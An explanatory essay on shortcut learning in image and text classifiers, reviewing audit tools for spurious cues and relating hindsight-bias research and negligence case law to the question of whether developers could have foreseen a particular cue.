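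Calculating utility requires only the records, but measuring detectability requires some training. The researchers split the dataset into parts, train a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the input, and collect its predictions for the part they left out. They repeat this until every example has a predicted attribute, Â. Then

detectability = H(A) − H(A|Â),

which is high if the predictions closely match the real attribute.

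A network might predict the attribute indirectly, by detecting the disease and inferring the attribute from it. When the disease affects how the input looks, the researchers prevent this by training a separate network for each label. Among patients who all have the disease, detecting it gives no information about the attribute.

Attributes that score high on both measures are the most likely shortcuts. G-AUDIT would very probably have flagged the hospital in the X-ray data, because networks could identify it almost perfectly.

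Drenkow and colleagues tried the audit on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant from benign. Because they adjusted the scores for chance and rescaled them so that 1 is a perfect match, the utilities in this table aren't comparable with the 0.155 bits above.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
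| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original height and width stand out on both measures. A network could predict the original size even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. They suggest that size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic, which may leave other traces in the picture. Age is almost as informative about malignancy, but a network can barely predict it from a picture. Skin colour is easier to predict but gives no information about the label.

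To find out how much damage a cue with a utility as low as 0.05 could do, the researchers planted an obvious artificial marker in the pictures and varied how well it predicted the label. They then tested the classifiers on pictures where the marker always indicated the wrong label. A marker with a utility of about 0.05 lowered the AUC by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their relationship to the label rarely reverses completely.

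A high detectability score doesn't show that a classifier will use the attribute. The score measures whether a network can read the attribute when that is its sole task, so it is only a rough guide to the attribute's availability. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports an example from synthetic training data for language models. A classifier could detect a real statistical trace in the data, but an experiment found no measurable difference in how much the trained models relied on it.

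The larger limitation is that G-AUDIT can't flag an attribute that nobody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically detect cues that researchers had found by hand, such as the chest drains in X-rays. But someone would first have to record which X-rays show a drain, and anyone who thought to do that would already suspect the drains. The same applies to the metal token. For pictures, then, the audit is good at ranking candidate cues, but people have to supply them. Some of these candidates, such as image width, are closer to a cue family than to a particular cue.

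### Marking phrases in tribunal judgments

Text is easier to search, because a list of phrases can cover everything that a simple classifier receives. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that use short summaries of judgments to predict whether claims at UK employment tribunals succeed. Judges write their judgments after deciding the case, so the wording can reveal the outcome. Someone predicting a case before the hearing wouldn't have phrases such as "claimant failed to".

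One of the best classifiers represented each summary by the three-word phrases it contained, from a list of 5,000. The researchers gave this list to DeepSeek, a language model, and asked which phrases plausibly revealed the outcome. They did not give DeepSeek the correct outcomes or the classifier's coefficients, which are its weights on each phrase. DeepSeek marked 200 phrases, or 4%.

The researchers then tested how much the classifier depended on these phrases. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that is averaged over three outcomes (win, loss and other). For each outcome, the score combines the share of the classifier's predictions that are right with the share of claims with that outcome that it finds.

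| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| All in training, but not the 200 marked ones in the test | 60.85 |
| Only the unmarked ones, in both training and the test | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 marked ones, in both | 56.07 |

Legal experts who worked from the same summaries scored about 51, so the classifier beat them using only the marked phrases. Marked phrases were also more likely than the others to have large coefficients. The language model had therefore identified some of the cues the classifier relied on without information about how the classifier worked.

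Removing the marked phrases reduced the classifier's performance very little, especially when the researchers retrained it without them. Watson and colleagues infer that the classifier can still learn legitimate signals. That may be too optimistic, because the other 4,800 phrases come from the same summaries and could reveal the outcome in less obvious ways.

The marking was also unreliable. Two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. The language model agreed with one expert on 67% and with the other on 53%, which is close to a coin toss. One marked phrase with a large coefficient was "unauthorised deduction from". This is probably part of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim that someone could name before the hearing. If so, some of the 56.07 came from legitimate information.

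### Explanations that miss unsuspected cues

Developers who can't list the possible cues beforehand can still examine the classifier after training. Researchers using heatmaps found the tag on the horse photographs without looking for it, which suggests that explanations of a classifier's answers might be enough to find unforeseen cues.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested such audits with planted cues. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each task, the pictures of one class carried a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue only if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of the network's answers to that class.

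Heatmaps highlighted the tag when the picture contained one, but a developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. The researchers compared heatmaps of such pictures between networks that relied on the tag and normal networks, and concluded that the differences wouldn't reliably alert anyone. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag even when the network ignored it. Reliance on the blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who already suspected it.

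The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some of the 200 knew about the possible spurious cues. Besides heatmaps, the researchers tried concept scores, which measure how much an answer depends on a concept the user chooses, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), for classifiers that relied on a planted cue.

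| Explanation | People who didn't know about the cues | People who knew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and had concept scores rejected the bad classifiers. People who didn't know about the cues still seem to have been slightly more suspicious of the bad classifiers when they had heatmaps or concept scores, since they gave normal ones a median rating of 4.

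In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain information that people can't see. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time when the explanations were heatmaps and 80% to 89% when they were influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the classifier was trained on other networks with the same planted cue, so the experiment doesn't show that it could detect a new cue.

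### Tools that propose the cue themselves

Some newer tools don't require the user to suspect a particular cue beforehand. UNMASK, the text tool by Ravuru and Srivastava, turns each pattern its language model generates into a small program that checks whether a sentence contains it. Users can then count every pattern across the whole training set.

The later step of rewriting sentences to test the classifier itself was important. In one pattern in MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". This pattern multiplied the odds of a particular label by about ten, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. An audit of the data alone would have ranked it as a serious risk.

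UNMASK also rediscovered some known cues in a collection of online comments, where classifiers learn to associate mentions of certain groups of people with toxicity. Its patterns covered six of the eight such groups that other researchers had labelled, missing "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranked single words by their correlation with the label found none, because its top ten words were all insults.

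For images, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for cues in a classifier's mistakes. They split the activity in one of its layers into recurring patterns called concepts, such as sea or feathers. For each mistake, they then calculate how this activity would have to change to make the correct answer more likely. If a classifier relies on the sea to recognise waterbirds, correcting a waterbird that it missed should switch the sea concept on. Correcting a landbird that it called a waterbird should switch the concept off. The score for each concept is

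½ × (share of missed birds where it switches on + share of false alarms where it switches off),

with changes in the opposite direction subtracted. For example, if the sea switches on for 70% of the missed waterbirds and off for 60% of the false alarms, it scores 0.65.

On Waterbirds, the concepts that scored above 0.55 were mostly background. The researchers chose that threshold partly because it worked well on Waterbirds, so CelebA is a fairer test. The method only partly recovered CelebA's known cue, gender. None of the concepts correlated strongly with gender, and the flagged ones seemed to respond to hair shape and length.

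Even so, suppressing the flagged concepts helped. The researchers grouped the pictures by label and known cue, such as blond men, and measured accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst. This accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA and from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave averages of 45.4% on CelebA and 43.7% on Waterbirds. The random results for CelebA varied a lot between runs, so the evidence is stronger for Waterbirds.

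*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method for testing whether a network uses a cue that someone already suspects. It compares heatmaps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute. If the audited network and the attribute network give weight to the same regions more than the balanced network would explain, the audited network is probably using the attribute.

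In one experiment, the researchers made patients' sex a strong cue for fluid around the lungs. The audited network's correlation with the attribute network was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as they added exceptions to the training data.

The same experiment shows that finding an attribute inside a network isn't enough to conclude that the network uses it. A simple classifier could read the patients' sex from one audited network's internal activity with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was still 0.909 for the balanced network, which relied on sex much less.

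| Tool | What it needs | What it returns | Known cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Training texts and the classifier | Named patterns, and the effect of removing each | Found word overlap, negation and six of eight identity groups |
| Gradient probes (Vitry and colleagues) | The classifier and labelled pictures, including some it gets wrong | Ranked concepts, shown as pieces of pictures | Found the background in Waterbirds, but gender only partly in CelebA |
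| OSCAR (Achara and colleagues) | Pictures with the suspected attribute labelled | Correlations and a map of the regions involved | Tracked the strength of a cue that the researchers had named |

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses a similar three-network method and also needs labels for the suspected attribute.

Success rates for planted cues are also available for audio and time-series data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious cues in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them. The paper's audit tool described three of the four clearly and described the last, which was wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that hadn't learned a shortcut. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025)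 reports a 79% success rate at identifying which class a planted shortcut affected, which doesn't require naming the cue.

These tools partly address the concern raised by Adebayo and colleagues. Unlike OSCAR, UNMASK, the gradient probes and the audio tool can point to a cue the user never suspected. But each has limits. UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can check, which excludes most differences in topic or tone. The gradient probes need enough mistakes to analyse, and they work poorly on cues that are spread across a picture.

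The tests were also easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew which cues to expect. A better test would be to plant a cue such as a blurred background, without telling the tool's users, and see whether they could name it. With the gradient probes, users would see pieces of blurred background and might well conclude that the cue was the scenery rather than the blur.

### What each level of foresight allows

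Some remedies work even if nobody identifies the cue. An external test requires only a suspicion that there is one, and the joint network's lower score at Indiana was a warning whether or not anyone had thought of the hospital as a cue. Other remedies require someone to name the cue, though not always precisely.

| Remedy | What someone must know about the cue |
|---|---|
| External test | Nothing |
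| Retraining against unnamed shortcuts | Nothing, but the method needs examples that the classifier gets wrong |
| Collecting every class from the same sources | The cue family, such as traces of the hospital or equipment |
| Rebalancing the data | The attribute to balance, and its value for each example |
| Training with group labels | The attribute, and its value for each example |
| Masking | The particular cue, and where it appears in the input |

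A group label combines the class with the cue, such as "waterbird on water". Some training methods use these labels to give extra weight to the groups on which the classifier does worst. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, point out that the labels are expensive and can't capture subtle cues, such as particular pixels. Their method takes examples that belong to different classes but get the same answer from the classifier, and finds internal features that lead to that answer for all of them. It then retrains the last layer so that those features no longer support the answer, without anyone having to work out what the features represent.

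An audit can also supply missing group labels for retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT on the online comments, using the patterns from UNMASK as group labels. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used labels made by people. But with a different retraining method, groups based on single words did better than UNMASK's (69.3% versus 66.0%).

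How precisely a developer must name the cue depends on the remedy. Masking the metal token would remove only one clue to the hospital, while equalising the pneumonia rates between hospitals would make every such clue useless. For the second remedy, the developer needs to suspect that the network relies on the hospital but doesn't need to know how it recognises the hospital.

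## How hindsight merges the two claims

When a shortcut is discovered, people often ask whether the developers should have foreseen it. They have to judge what someone could have known before the cue was identified, but they already know what it was. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a research review, describes the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. By 2012, more than 800 scholarly papers had discussed it.

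### One war, four endings

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) introduced the standard experiments. In the first one, people read a passage of about 150 words on an event they probably didn't know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkhas were few but fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats.

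Everyone saw the same four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as the real one, and for three of these groups that ending was false. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how likely each ending had been.

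People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while people who thought the British had won gave it 57.2%. Likewise, people who thought the Gurkhas had won, which never happened, gave that ending 38.4%, compared with 21.3% from people who didn't know the ending. Each of the four groups believed a different ending, and their estimates for those endings add up to 171%, so the same few facts about Nepal could make any of the four look fairly predictable.

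Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The rise averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

In the next experiment, Fischhoff told everyone an ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending, the error was 8.7 points. Neither instruction reduced the effect significantly.

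The participants also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage from 1 to 7. In one version of the experiment, people who thought the British had won rated the officers' hard-won caution 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among people who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who didn't know the ending. A dataset likewise has many features that could look like warning signs, and knowing which cue a classifier used may change which of those features seem to have mattered.

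Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately fit an outcome together with everything else they know about the event, without noticing. He also suggests that they may reason backwards from the outcome. He compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost.

People can even misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When participants believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A researcher who sincerely remembers expecting a classifier to use a particular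 cue may therefore be wrong, so a written record of the prediction is much better evidence than a memory of it.

### Study results that seem obvious

Hindsight bias affects how people judge scientific results, and a report that a classifier uses a shortcut is one such result. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff. All participants read how some studies worked. One group also saw the results, while the other considered the same results as possibilities. The group that saw the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the study. Asking people who knew the results to explain how the opposite could have happened reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

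Chen and colleagues successfully replicated this experiment with 608 people in 2021, according to FORRT's replication database entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings in both groups followed a bell curve, the average person who knew a result would have given it a higher predictability rating than about 66% of the people who didn't know it.

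The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had made a similar point without an experiment in 1949, in *The American Soldier*, a guide to a huge set of studies of US soldiers in the Second World War. He listed several findings, each with a plausible reason, that seemed too obvious to need a survey. One was that Southern soldiers coped better with the heat of the Pacific islands than Northern ones, and another was that better-educated men had more psychological symptoms than less-educated ones. He then revealed that the surveys had found the opposite in every case. If he had listed the real findings, readers would probably have found those obvious too.

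Someone could play the same trick with shortcuts. It sounds obvious that a network would use the copyright tag to recognise horses, because the tag looks much the same wherever it appears. It would sound just as obvious that a network would ignore the tag, because it is tiny and most horse pictures don't have one. In fact, one classifier relied on the tag and another ignored it.

Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, found a similar effect with ordinary facts. He asked people questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Some saw the correct answers marked and had to respond as they would have without them. They overestimated how well they would have done. Even when the answers were most surprising, people didn't say they would never have known them.

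#### How solid the effect is

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 study, from 2021, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

Munnich and colleagues also found little bias in a variation on the 1977 experiment with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. The participants read about four real studies, including one on television and language delay in children. Some also saw the results, with or without an explanation. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of surprise and of how likely each result was to recur. Only two of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference.

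Before giving any ratings, though, all the participants had to explain how the study could have turned out differently. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed hindsight bias, but they didn't run a version without the exercise to check. If they're right, the exercise would be a practical remedy, because anyone can do it in a few minutes.

The wider evidence still favours a real effect. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on the 1975 paper, reports that later studies found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and safety engineering. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work. Fischhoff told people about the bias and how they might avoid it in a 1976 study, and this made no appreciable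 difference. So developers can't assume that reading about hindsight bias has made them immune to it.

### From "some cue" to "this cue"

These experiments didn't involve classifiers, but they suggest how someone could come to believe that they had foreseen a particular shortcut. It could happen in four steps:

1. They learn the cue. For example, they see a heatmap in which the metal token in the corner of an X-ray lights up.
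2. They file it under a kind of failure they already know. The token reminds them of the tank story, so it feels familiar, even though the tank story is about the weather.
3. The other candidates drop out of view. The scanner and the image processing could also have told a network which hospital an X-ray came from, but the heatmap has made the token look like the answer.
4. Their certainty about the general claim passes to the specific one. They had good reason to expect the network to use some sign of the hospital, and now they feel that they had good reason to expect the token.

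The third step fits what Fischhoff found about relevance, and it may be even easier with shortcuts. His participants had all four endings in front of them when they made their estimates, whereas a short account of a shortcut usually mentions only the cue that the classifier used. Retellings also leave out details that would make the cue seem less natural. For example, people who hear about the huskies and wolves often don't hear that the researchers deliberately chose training photos with snow behind the wolves but not the huskies.

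The evidence for the fourth step is weaker because the effect in Fischhoff's experiment was modest. Learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and the largest increase was 3.5-fold. In the mushroom example, the classifier had a 10% chance of using baskets, or odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%, and multiplying them by 3.5 gives a chance of 28%.

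That is a real distortion, but the result is still far below the 88% chance that the classifier would use at least one spurious cue. Hindsight bias of the usual size would make baskets look more foreseeable than they were, but not almost certain. People who feel that baskets were almost certain have probably switched, without noticing, to the easier question of whether the classifier would use any spurious cue. The phrase "We knew this would happen" makes the switch easy because "this" can refer to either claim. The critics of Clever Hans may have made the same switch when they said they had been right all along, since they had suspected signals but apparently not the head movement.

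A researcher could test the fourth step with a version of Fischhoff's design. Five groups would read the same description of the mushroom photographs. The researcher would tell each of four groups that the classifier had relied on a different cue, such as baskets, knives, moss or camera flash, and tell the fifth nothing about the result. Everyone would then estimate how likely the classifier had been to use each cue, and how likely it had been to use any spurious cue at all. Ordinary hindsight bias would make each of the four groups rate its own cue somewhat higher than the fifth group did. If people also transfer their certainty from the general claim to the specific one, those ratings should be close to the ratings for "any spurious cue".

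### How broadly a court describes the harm

Courts have struggled with a similar problem in negligence law. Defendants are generally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes it, and three well-known cases from the 1960s came out differently for that reason.

The leading case is *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. The ship's engineers carelessly spilled a lot of oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where people were welding. According to Quimbee's study aid on the case for law students, the wharf's supervisor asked whether the oil could catch fire, heard that it couldn't, and told the welders to carry on. A few days later something floating in the oil caught fire, and the fire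 spread to the wharf.

The trial judge found that the ship's operators could have foreseen the slight damage that the spilled oil itself did to the wharf, but couldn't reasonably have known that oil spread on water would burn. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled against the wharf's owners. It decided that the operators weren't liable for the fire damage just because they could have foreseen the damage from the oil itself.

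In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore and knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because a child playing with a paraffin lamp could be expected to get burned, even if the explosion could not have been foreseen.

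*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) had the opposite outcome. A factory worker accidentally knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot molten chemicals. The splash hurt nobody. But a minute or two later the heat broke down the cover, a reaction nobody then knew was possible, and the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. His lawyers argued that burns from the liquid were foreseeable because it could have splashed him. The Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash and ruled against him.

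| Case | Broad description | Narrow description | Description the court used | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wagon Mound* | Damage from spilled oil | Damage from burning oil | Narrow | No |
| *Hughes* | Burns from a lamp | Burns from an exploding lamp | Broad | Yes |
| *Doughty* | Burns from hot liquid | Burns from a chemical eruption | Narrow | No |

It is hard to see a principle that separates *Hughes* from *Doughty*. In both cases, an obviously dangerous source of heat burned the victim in a way that nobody expected.

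Shortcuts raise the same difficulty. A patient harmed by a network that reads X-rays could say the developers should have foreseen that it would use something other than the lungs. The developers could reply that nobody could have foreseen that it would use a metal token. Both statements might be true, and a judge would have to decide how broadly to describe the failure before deciding whether it was foreseeable. Judges and lawyers argue about the description openly, but in conversation people can switch from one description to the other without realising it.

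### A flood in Duluth

Courts also have to deal with hindsight bias, because people sue only after an accident has happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much this matters with a hypothetical case about a drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or debris got stuck under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. The city could prevent this by paying someone $100,000 a year to operate the bridge through the winter. A flood would cost $1,000,000.

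The experiment used a standard legal test of reasonable care, in which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under this test, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood in any year is above 10%.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched a slide show with a recorded soundtrack. Some saw a planning meeting held before the city had decided about the operator. Others saw a trial in which the city had decided against the operator, a flood had followed, and a bakery was suing for the damage. The evidence was practically the same in both versions, and the judge told those who saw the trial to use only what the city had known when it decided.

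At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 people (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 other people (57%) found the city negligent for not doing so.

The judge also warned roughly half the people at the trial about hindsight and asked them to think of ways things could have turned out differently. This made no difference. Of those who were warned, 56% held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who weren't. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people in more successful experiments had to state their reasons for other outcomes, whereas the judge only asked people to think about them.

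Factors other than hindsight bias could explain part of the gap. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome look more predictable, from outcome bias, which makes people assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. People at the trial did give higher probabilities for a flood, as hindsight bias would predict, but many of the estimates fell close to the 10% line, so some people may have decided who should pay and then picked a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski also note that people might underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, in which case part of the gap comes from estimates at the planning meeting that were too low.

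A reviewer who knows that a classifier failed at a new hospital is in the same position as the people at the trial. They may well think the developers were careless not to check for a token, although most other developers wouldn't have checked either.

### When "we knew this would happen" is fair

Many people who say they saw a shortcut coming may be claiming only that the classifier would use some spurious cue, and that claim is often right. To check, we can adapt a question Fischhoff suggested in 1976 for any new fact, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", though he had no evidence that asking it reduced hindsight bias. For shortcuts, we would ask whether they would also have said "we knew this would happen" if the heatmap had highlighted the edges of the X-ray or the patient's shoulders. If so, they foresaw the kind of failure, and the classifier's use of the token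 isn't evidence that they foresaw anything more specific.

#### Learning from the result

It can also be sensible to revise a view of the past. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that courts have failed to consider systematically that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was beforehand. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that in eight mushroom clubs out of nine, a classifier has a 5% chance of using baskets, but that in the ninth club nearly everyone uses a basket for edible mushrooms, which raises the chance to 50%. Someone who doesn't know which sort of club this is should give baskets a chance of

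8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 50% = 10%.

If the classifier then turns out to use baskets, this is probably the sort of club where people use them a lot. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that rises from 1/9 to 5/9. The best estimate of how likely the classifier was to use baskets is now

4/9 × 5% + 5/9 × 50% = 30%.

Going from 10% to 30% is correct reasoning, but 10% was the right answer given what the sceptic knew beforehand. The higher figure suggests that the photographs contained a clue, so someone who had looked through them might have made a better prediction.

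Hindsight bias may be a side effect of updating knowledge. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias*, propose that people update their knowledge when they learn an outcome, then use the updated knowledge to reconstruct what they had thought earlier. Their model accounted for about 75% of the cases in which people's recalled judgments had moved towards or away from the outcome. Helping people retrieve what they had known before reduced the bias.

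On this account, learning about shortcuts both helps and misleads people. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned only about other objects of the same sort, though they also got better at estimating new ones. Similarly, a radiologist who reads about rulers in pictures of skin lesions might get better at guessing which cues an X-ray classifier will use, but also overrate how well they would have guessed before.

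#### Blame without the particular cue

Someone can also deserve blame for a shortcut without having been able to name the cue. Another case about the Sydney Harbour fire shows how. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the Privy Council ruled in favour of the owners of some ships that had burned at the wharf. This time, the evidence suggested that a competent engineer would have known there was a slight risk of fire. The judges decided that a slight risk was enough, because stopping the leak would have been easy and cost nothing.

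The same point can be shown with numbers, using the legal test from Kamin and Rachlinski. Suppose that releasing a bad mushroom classifier would cost the club $10,000 and that any precaution costs $2,000. A precaution is then worth taking if it has more than a 20% chance of preventing the loss. Editing the baskets out of every photograph helps only if the classifier would otherwise have used them. The chance of that is 10%, so the editing isn't worth the money. Testing the classifier on another club's photographs could reveal almost any of the twenty cues, and there is an 88% chance that the classifier uses at least one. Even if the test caught only half of the bad classifiers, it would have a 44% chance of preventing the loss, so it would be worth the money.

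So the precaution determines how specific the foresight has to be. It would be fair to blame the club for skipping the test, but not for leaving the baskets in. Most of the COVID-19 imaging papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed reported only internal tests, and critics can object to that without claiming that anyone should have predicted that a classifier would use the position of the patients' shoulders.

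This argument depends on the test being easy to run and reasonably good at catching shortcuts. Early in the pandemic, some teams may have had no way to get X-rays from another source. An external test also misses any cue that predicts the label in both places, such as baskets if the other club's members use them too.

#### Whether this applies to researchers

Most participants in these experiments were students, and none of the experiments asked machine-learning researchers about shortcuts. It is reasonable to infer that researchers have the same bias, since psychologists have found it in so many groups. Experience with a task tends to reduce hindsight bias, which might protect experts. But experts also know more old cases than beginners do, so they can more easily match a new cue to one of them, which might make the cue seem predictable in hindsight.

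In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (2026), Blank, Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 351 scientists who were presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, meaning they had recorded their questions and planned analysis before seeing the results. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that preregistering a study had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how expected its results seemed afterwards, although many scientists believe that preregistration protects them from thinking they expected the results all along. Blank and colleagues concluded that hindsight bias is probably less general than psychologists had assumed.

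That is one possible reading, but the correlation would also be close to zero if all the presenters overestimated how much they had expected, whether or not they had preregistered. Either way, writing down a prediction may do little to change how foreseeable the result feels to the predictor, though it lets others check whether the prediction named the cue.
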